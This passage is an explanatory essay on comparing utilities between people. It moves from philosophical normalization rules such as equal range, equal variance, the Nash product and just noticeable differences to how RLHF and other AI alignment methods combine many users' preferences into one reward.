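In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think there is a principled way to choose a rule. They concentrate on a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to put the theories' verdicts on one scale, which has the same mathematical form as comparing utilities between people. They judge a rule by whether it gives each theory, or each person, an "equal say".

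They argue that equal range fails this test. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie. A theory that sorts everything into permitted and forbidden treats almost every choice between the two as a choice between best and worst, which gives it far too much influence. A committee member who rated every proposal either perfect or intolerable would have the same advantage.

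The authors prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Ann's variance is about 0.18 and Bob's is 0.25, so k is the square root of Ann's variance divided by the square root of Bob's, or about 0.84. This is below 0.9, so equal variance picks A. Bob's unit shrinks because he puts two options at the top of his scale and two at the bottom, while three of Ann's four are close together.

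One of their arguments for the rule is that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence. If influence is measured as distance from that indifference, people have equal influence when their utilities are equally far from it. This means equal variance if distance is the ordinary straight-line kind, but the argument leads back to equal range if distance is the largest gap on any single option. They find straight-line distance more natural and support it with a second argument, based on voting power, but they call their conclusion tentative.

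The result under equal variance also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone enters A twice, perhaps as "the park" and "the park, with the paperwork filed on Tuesday". Ann's utilities are now more spread out and Bob's slightly less, so k rises to about 0.97 and the choice switches from A to B. Bob could also get his way by lying. If he claims that C is worth 0 to him, his variance falls, k again rises to about 0.97, and B wins. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator of the three authors, notes that no normalization that respects unanimous preferences can avoid either dependence on irrelevant options or vulnerability to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

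Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that rescaling separately for each decision can also produce cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. They therefore propose fixing the scale once, across all the decisions that might arise, weighting each by its initial probability. This would stop a newly discovered option from changing the scale, but hardly anyone could do the calculation. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not necessarily a practical method for choosing.

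It is less clear whether equal say has anything to do with how much people gain, and the authors disagree among themselves about this. They allow that a normalization might describe real comparisons, or might be a fair way to proceed whatever the real comparisons are. A group could decide to limit the influence of someone with very strong preferences even if that person might really gain more than everyone else. The difference matters for Harsanyi's purposes because a utilitarian wants to know who gains more, and a fair voting rule does not provide that information.

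### The Nash product

Another rule, the Nash product, avoids choosing a unit. Kaneko and Nakamura proposed it as a measure of social welfare in 1979. It multiplies together each person's gain over a bad reference outcome, so multiplying all Bob's utilities by ten makes every product ten times as large and leaves the ranking the same. Equal proportional increases in gains count equally, so doubling Ann's gain is worth as much as doubling Bob's, whatever the size of each gain.

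The product of Ann's and Bob's gains over D is 0 for option A, because Bob gains nothing, and 0.1 for B. A lottery with a 44% chance of A and a 56% chance of B gives Ann an expected gain of 0.50 and Bob 0.56, for a product of about 0.28. No other lottery over the four options has a higher product.

A weighted sum could never rank this lottery above both A and B, because the value of a lottery under such a sum lies between the values of its outcomes. Anyone who adopts the Nash product must therefore give up Harsanyi's assumption that the social preference satisfies the axioms for choice under risk. Some people will think that is reasonable if it gives both Ann and Bob a chance. But the rule also requires everyone to accept the reference outcome. If the group adds E and measures gains from E, the best lottery has a 94% chance of A.

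### Barely noticeable improvements

The oldest of these proposals uses the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as its unit. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested that this increase is equal for everybody, and called this "a first principle incapable of proof". In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive it from something simpler. Ng (2024), in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains the main axiom, which is that social welfare goes up if half the population notices an improvement and nobody in the other half notices a loss. Since the axiom applies to any half, a just noticeable difference has to count equally whoever experiences it.

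Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that under this axiom, society would approve of taking a cent from Bob, who doesn't notice, to give Ann a gain that she does notice. They think this feels like deception. In their own axiom, only one person's situation changes at a time, and society prefers the change exactly when that person does.

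The axiom produces a sum because people are indifferent only to small differences. Most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they eventually notice if we keep adding grains. Suppose Ann prefers one thing to another only when its utility is more than δ higher, and Bob has a δ of his own. Society also has a threshold, and the axiom requires it to reach that threshold whenever Ann or Bob reaches theirs. One noticeable step for either of them therefore adds the same amount to social utility, and the total depends on how many steps each person goes up or down. This is a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1/δ. Strictly, this holds only for options that are whole numbers of steps apart.

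The rule depends on the smallest change each person can notice, which the table of options doesn't contain. If Ann can notice changes of 0.05 on her scale and Bob can notice changes of 0.1 on his, her unit contains twenty steps and his contains ten. Then k is 0.5 and the rule picks A. If we swap their thresholds, k is 2 and the rule picks B. Adding E makes no difference in either case, which is an advantage over equal range.

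The rule also fits some common moral judgements. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra hundred metres between the car and the door, while a healthy one may not. An extra dollar makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving, but not to someone who already spends $500 a day. In other cases the rule gives worse answers. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing an excellent bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a person who can barely tell them apart. The rule gives the connoisseur the excellent bottle, even though his palate may be the product of a lifetime of wealth. They reply that the other person could learn to appreciate wine, so sharing the good bottles may be better over a longer period. That reply depends on people being able to learn, so it doesn't help someone whose senses are permanently dull but who cares a great deal about the few differences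 they can detect.

### A shared unit

In August 2026, Caradonna and Raines showed in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that several of these rules have the same structure. They call people's utilities comparable when all of them are measured in one unit. In their simplest case, there is a good, and each extra unit of it raises everybody's utility by one, whatever else they have. More generally, the unit can be any change that comes in amounts, physical or not, provided everyone wants more of it and adding the same amount to two options never alters anyone's preference between them.

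When people choose among lotteries, a shift in probability can serve as the common unit of utility. Suppose everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, as they would if the prizes were sums of money. If the unit is a fixed amount of probability moved from the worst prize to the best, adding up the utilities gives relative utilitarianism. Other shifts that everyone welcomes give Harsanyi's sum with other weights. If the unit is instead a fixed *percentage* increase in the chance of every prize except the worst, the comparable utilities are logarithms, and adding them ranks options as the Nash product does, by multiplying gains. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences are varied enough, these units and blends of them are the only ones possible.

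This narrows the choice considerably. In a varied population, the cubes of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no common unit, so a planner cannot consistently put them on one scale. This gives Harsanyi a partial answer to Sen and Weymark. Caradonna and Raines also show that a planner who compares only differences in the common unit, and otherwise satisfies conditions like Arrow's, must add the utilities with equal weights.

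But several units can be valid at once, and they can lead to different decisions. Ann and Bob would both welcome moving probability from D to B. Moving ten percentage points raises Ann's expected utility by 0.01 and Bob's by 0.1. If that shift is the unit, it counts equally for both of them, so k is 0.1 and A wins easily. They would also both welcome moving probability from D to an even chance of A or B. Moving ten percentage points this way raises Ann's expected utility by 0.055 and Bob's by 0.05, so with this unit k is 1.1 and B wins. Anyone can measure either shift without knowing what Ann and Bob feel, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between such units takes further economic or ethical considerations.

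They also say that comparable utilities need not reflect how much satisfaction people actually feel. If the common unit is an extra helping of some ordinary good, it counts the same for a rich man as for a poor one, even if it matters more to one of them. The economists whom Robbins criticised had argued for redistribution on the ground that an extra pound matters more to a poor man than to a rich one.

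## How AI researchers put many users' preferences on one scale, up to 2026

Developers of AI systems routinely combine people's preferences, usually without deciding on a unit for comparing them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses by how much it predicts people will prefer them. They then train the AI system to produce responses with high scores. Most developers pool everybody's choices and fit a single reward model, so one set of scores represents people who disagree.

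Some AI researchers knew that this was Harsanyi's problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the aggregation theorem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites him among the supporters of preference-based alignment who admit that combining many people's preferences is difficult. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed personalizing reward models and also merging different users' preferences, and Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the system for the group it serves worst. This applies Rawls's maximin principle to reward models, so it requires utility levels that can be compared between groups.

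### A unit based on inconsistency

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choices as partly random. If u is a person's utility function, the probability that the person picks x over y is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

When the two utilities are equal, the person picks each option half the time. The probability of picking the option with higher utility is 73% when the utilities differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 99.995% when they differ by 10.

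Unlike the choices among lotteries that Harsanyi relied on, these choices seem to fix the size of each person's unit. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes his predicted behaviour from picking the library over the park 73% of the time to picking it almost always. Only the zero point remains arbitrary. If Ann picks the park 88% of the time and Bob picks the library 73% of the time, Ann gains 2 from the park and Bob gains 1 from the library, so the town should build the park.

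But this unit depends on an assumption about noise. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) sets out a version of the model in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the random part follows the same distribution for everybody. If Bob's random part were three times as large as Ann's, his 73% would reflect a gain of 3 on her scale, and the library would win. Choices show only how large a utility difference is relative to the noise, so a careful annotator appears to have stronger preferences than a tired one, even if both care equally.

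The unit of Bradley–Terry utility closely resembles the just noticeable difference. Anyone facing a utility difference of about 1.1 picks the higher-utility option three times out of four, so adding these utilities across people gives equal weight to differences that they detect equally reliably. It also gives more weight to connoisseurs, because their consistent choices count as strong preferences. Argenziano and Gilboa defended their unit with an ethical axiom, whereas in RLHF the unit comes from the statistical model.

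Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to average users' utilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that Harsanyi's utilities cover lotteries, while theirs cover only outcomes that are certain. The two scales can differ even for one person. Someone might pick x over y 88% of the time and y over z 88% of the time, which puts y halfway between x and z on the Bradley–Terry scale. The same person might prefer y for certain to an even chance of x or z, which puts y closer to x than to z on Harsanyi's scale. Harsanyi's theorem would then support adding different numbers from those in the reward model.

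### How pooling treats strong preferences

Even if everyone's noise really is equal, standard RLHF does not recover the average utility. Aouad and colleagues show this with two types of user. Suppose 70% of users value a response at +1 compared with a default worth 0, while 30% value it at −10. The average is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3,

so a utilitarian would reject the response. But the first group picks it over the default 73% of the time and the second group almost never does, so it wins about 51.2% of all comparisons. The single reward that best fits this figure is about +0.05, and the system learns to prefer the response. If the minority valued it at −1,000 instead, the average would fall to −299.3 but the fitted reward would barely change, because people who never pick something cannot pick it less often.

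For linear reward models and normally distributed comparisons, Aouad and colleagues prove that pooling produces a weighted average of users' utilities. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the user's probability of picking the first response. This product is 0.25 for someone choosing at random, about 0.20 for someone who picks one response 73% of the time, and about 0.00005 for someone who does so 99.995% of the time. Standard RLHF therefore gives less weight to people with firm preferences.

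The paper's formula implies that as a user's utilities grow, their weight eventually shrinks in the same proportion, so the user's influence levels off. The paper nevertheless concludes that RLHF ignores the firmest users altogether in the limit. If all users are very decided, RLHF approximates dividing each person's utilities by the standard deviation of that person's utility differences and then averaging. This is the equal-variance rule that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defended on grounds of fairness. If all users are hesitant, their weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a plain average of Bradley–Terry utilities.

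Improving the fitting method cannot solve the problem in general. Aouad and colleagues report that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, showed that no method can recover the average utility for every possible population. The example with two types suggests why. If everybody valued the response at about +0.05, it would also win 51.2% of comparisons. This population would produce the same data as the divided one, whose average is −2.3, when each comparison comes from a different anonymous user. Questioning the same people repeatedly would help, but only up to a point. Someone who values the response at −10 picks it about once in 22,000 comparisons, so telling −10 from −1,000 could take tens of thousands of answers.

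Gölz and colleagues also study distortion, the factor by which a method's average utility can fall short of the best achievable in the worst case. The best possible guarantee is about β/2, where β measures how sharply people's choices respond to utility. This guarantee weakens as people become more decisive, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Nash learning from human feedback, which treats choosing a system as a game between competing candidates, achieves this guarantee. Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF does worse, and exponentially worse when developers limit how far training can move the system from its starting point.

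### When the majority agrees with the average

Aouad and colleagues respond by assuming that users differ symmetrically. For every user who values a response more than average, another values it less than average by the same amount. The majority then prefers whichever response has the higher average utility. Their "sign estimator" trains the reward model to match as many individual choices as possible, rather than to match how often people make each choice.

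Standard RLHF can go wrong even in a symmetric population. In one example, responses have two features, which we can call accuracy and brevity. Half the users give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy 0 and brevity 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But RLHF gives the first group less weight because its preferences are firmer, and so it rewards brevity. The sign estimator avoids this error.

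The sign estimator does not solve the example with −10, however. No group favors the response as strongly as the minority opposes it, so the population is not symmetric. The response still wins 51.2% of comparisons, and the sign estimator would recommend it too. The estimator does not measure how strongly people feel, and works only where strength of feeling would not overturn the majority's choice.

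The test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another in 43,834 pairs. A utility function was then fitted to each person's probabilities, and the average of these functions served as the correct answer. The standard reward model's direction was 63 degrees from this average, and the sign estimator reduced the gap to 41 degrees. It also reduced the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the average from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the correct answer was itself an average of utilities measured against noise, so the test could not show whether that was the right unit.

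### Exaggeration and voting

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum of utilities, with explicit weights chosen by a planner. They also show that ordinary RLHF already weights people's preferences implicitly. If the questions in training match those in use, the RLHF system gives everyone the same expected welfare as answering each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. People who label more of the data therefore have more influence.

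Under ordinary RLHF, annotators can gain by exaggerating their preferences. An annotator who slightly prefers one style of answer, and would honestly pick it 73% of the time, does better by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no best level of exaggeration, because exaggerating more always helps the annotator a little more. If every annotator does this, their choices lose the inconsistency that defined the unit.

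The paper's remedy is to count only which option each person prefers on each question. People then can't gain by exaggerating, because they don't report how strongly they prefer an option. One such rule is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person. The paper shows how to reproduce this rule's effects on welfare in a single model, at least approximately.

The cost is that a majority with mild preferences can override a minority with strong ones. In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all the welfare that was available. It did less damage in four sets of real choices:

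| Choices | Share of the best total welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

These percentages require a common scale. To get one, Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person's own choices, with the same penalty on large values for everybody, so a person's scale again depends mainly on how consistent their choices are. The penalty matters most for someone whose choices fit a linear utility function perfectly, because that person's fitted utilities would otherwise grow without limit. With the penalty, the size of those utilities depends partly on how many questions the person answered.

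This is a problem in the kidney data, where a person with larger fitted utilities may care more about who gets a kidney or may just have answered more carefully. Participants mostly agreed about which factors should count in a patient's favour but disagreed about how much. When they saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time.

The paper also adds limits on harm. A planner can require that nobody do worse than if the system chose at random, or that nobody lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten does not change whether either condition holds, so neither requires comparing utilities between people, whereas maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person does. Within these limits, a planner who wants the highest total still has to weigh different people's gains and losses against each other.

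### Rescaling each person's utilities

Other researchers normalize each person's utilities before combining them. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. The results differed on six objectives, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels. After about 40 questions per person, they had estimated how much weight each participant gave each objective.

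Doubling all of someone's weights leaves their ranking unchanged, so the researchers had to choose a scale. They used one that makes each person's weights add up to 1 and another that makes the squares of those weights add up to 1. The two scales give the same ranking for one person but can give different averages across people, although Zilberstein and colleagues call them equivalent. Suppose Ann cares only about years of life gained and Bob cares equally about all six objectives. Years of life get 58% of the combined weight if each person's weights add up to 1, but 41% if the squares do, because the second scale gives more total weight to people with several concerns.

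Making each person's weights add up to 1 is a version of the equal-range rule. The researchers measured every objective from 0 to 1, so the worst conceivable result is worth 0 and the best is worth 1 to everybody. Fixing the sum of the squared weights is a version of the equal-variance rule, since it equalizes the variance if the objectives vary independently and by the same amount. In the study's average, years of life gained received a weight of 0.37 and survival on the waiting list 0.28. In a simulation, a policy trained on the average achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Both percentages depend on how the researchers scaled each person's weights, because they are based on the averaged utility function.

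Scaling problems remain even when each user gets a separate system. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) train simulated robots to move in ways that different scripted users prefer. They don't add the users' rewards together, but they standardize each user's rewards so that they can use one training setting for everyone. To do this, they subtract the user's mean over a shared pool of movements and divide by the standard deviation. To decide whom to help next, they use each user's own reward model to rank that user's best available robot against the movements in the pool. Among the users whose best robot ranks above a minimum, they pick the one whose robot ranks lowest. They are therefore comparing levels between users, assuming that two users at the same percentile are equally well served.

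### Using rankings, or giving up aggregation

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) combine people's rankings of policies instead of adding their rewards. They study systems that act repeatedly, where a policy determines what the system does in each situation. There are infinitely many policies, so nobody can list and rank them all. They represent each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, so the set of possible policies forms a geometric shape. They can then express a policy's place in someone's ranking as a share of the shape's volume. This lets them use voting methods such as approval voting and the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it.

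Multiplying all of Bob's rewards by ten doesn't change his ranking of the policies, so it doesn't change the result. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly he prefers one policy to another. Aouad and colleagues report that Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that standard reward learning amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule based on rankings. Developers who thought they were averaging utilities may therefore have been using this rule instead.

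*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the idea that aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences as far as possible. It argues that preferences should not be the basis for describing or finding out what people value, or for deciding how a system should act. Accepting this argument would remove the need to justify adding up reward scores, but it would not by itself settle what a system should do when it can help Ann or Bob but not both. If the answer depends on who would gain more, someone still has to compare their gains.

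### One reward function for all users

Personalized reward models resemble part of Harsanyi's theory, though their designers may not have intended this. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which all users share a small set of basic reward functions and differ only in how much weight they give each one. The method splits these weights into a part common to the whole population and a part specific to each user. The researchers then tested whether the user-specific part helped predict choices between responses held out of training.

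In two large datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers found no reliable benefit from the part of the method that models individual users. In Community Alignment, removing that part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fitting it for new users from only five comparisons lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The method did detect individual differences when the researchers added them to artificial data. They caution that real users may still differ in weaker ways, or in ways the method cannot detect.

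If users in these datasets want much the same things, how developers combine their preferences matters less. But the test measured only how often the model predicted the preferred response. Multiplying Bob's rewards by ten would not change any of those predictions, so the result does not show that users care equally strongly.

A reward model that takes a response and a user's characteristics as inputs has the same form as Harsanyi's extended utility function, V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). The response replaces the person's position, Aᵢ, and the user's weights replace the characteristics, Rᵢ, that explain the person's tastes. Because one function produces the scores for every user, they can look like comparable amounts of satisfaction.

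The preference data used to train AI models do not justify comparing one user's scores with another's. Each example records which of two responses one person preferred. Suppose a model scores responses separately for two users, Ann and Bob. Adding 100 to all of Bob's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the data cannot show whether he is better off than Ann. Multiplying his scores by ten makes the model expect him to choose more consistently, but if the model allows some people's choices to be noisier than others', assuming more noise in Bob's choices can cancel this effect. More comparisons of the same kind would improve predictions of Bob's choices without showing how much his gains matter compared with Ann's. To learn that, developers would need evidence that compares the two people, such as observers' judgements about who gains more from a particular response. Harsanyi's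 impartial observer makes such judgements, but Harsanyi's critics saw no reason to expect all observers to agree.
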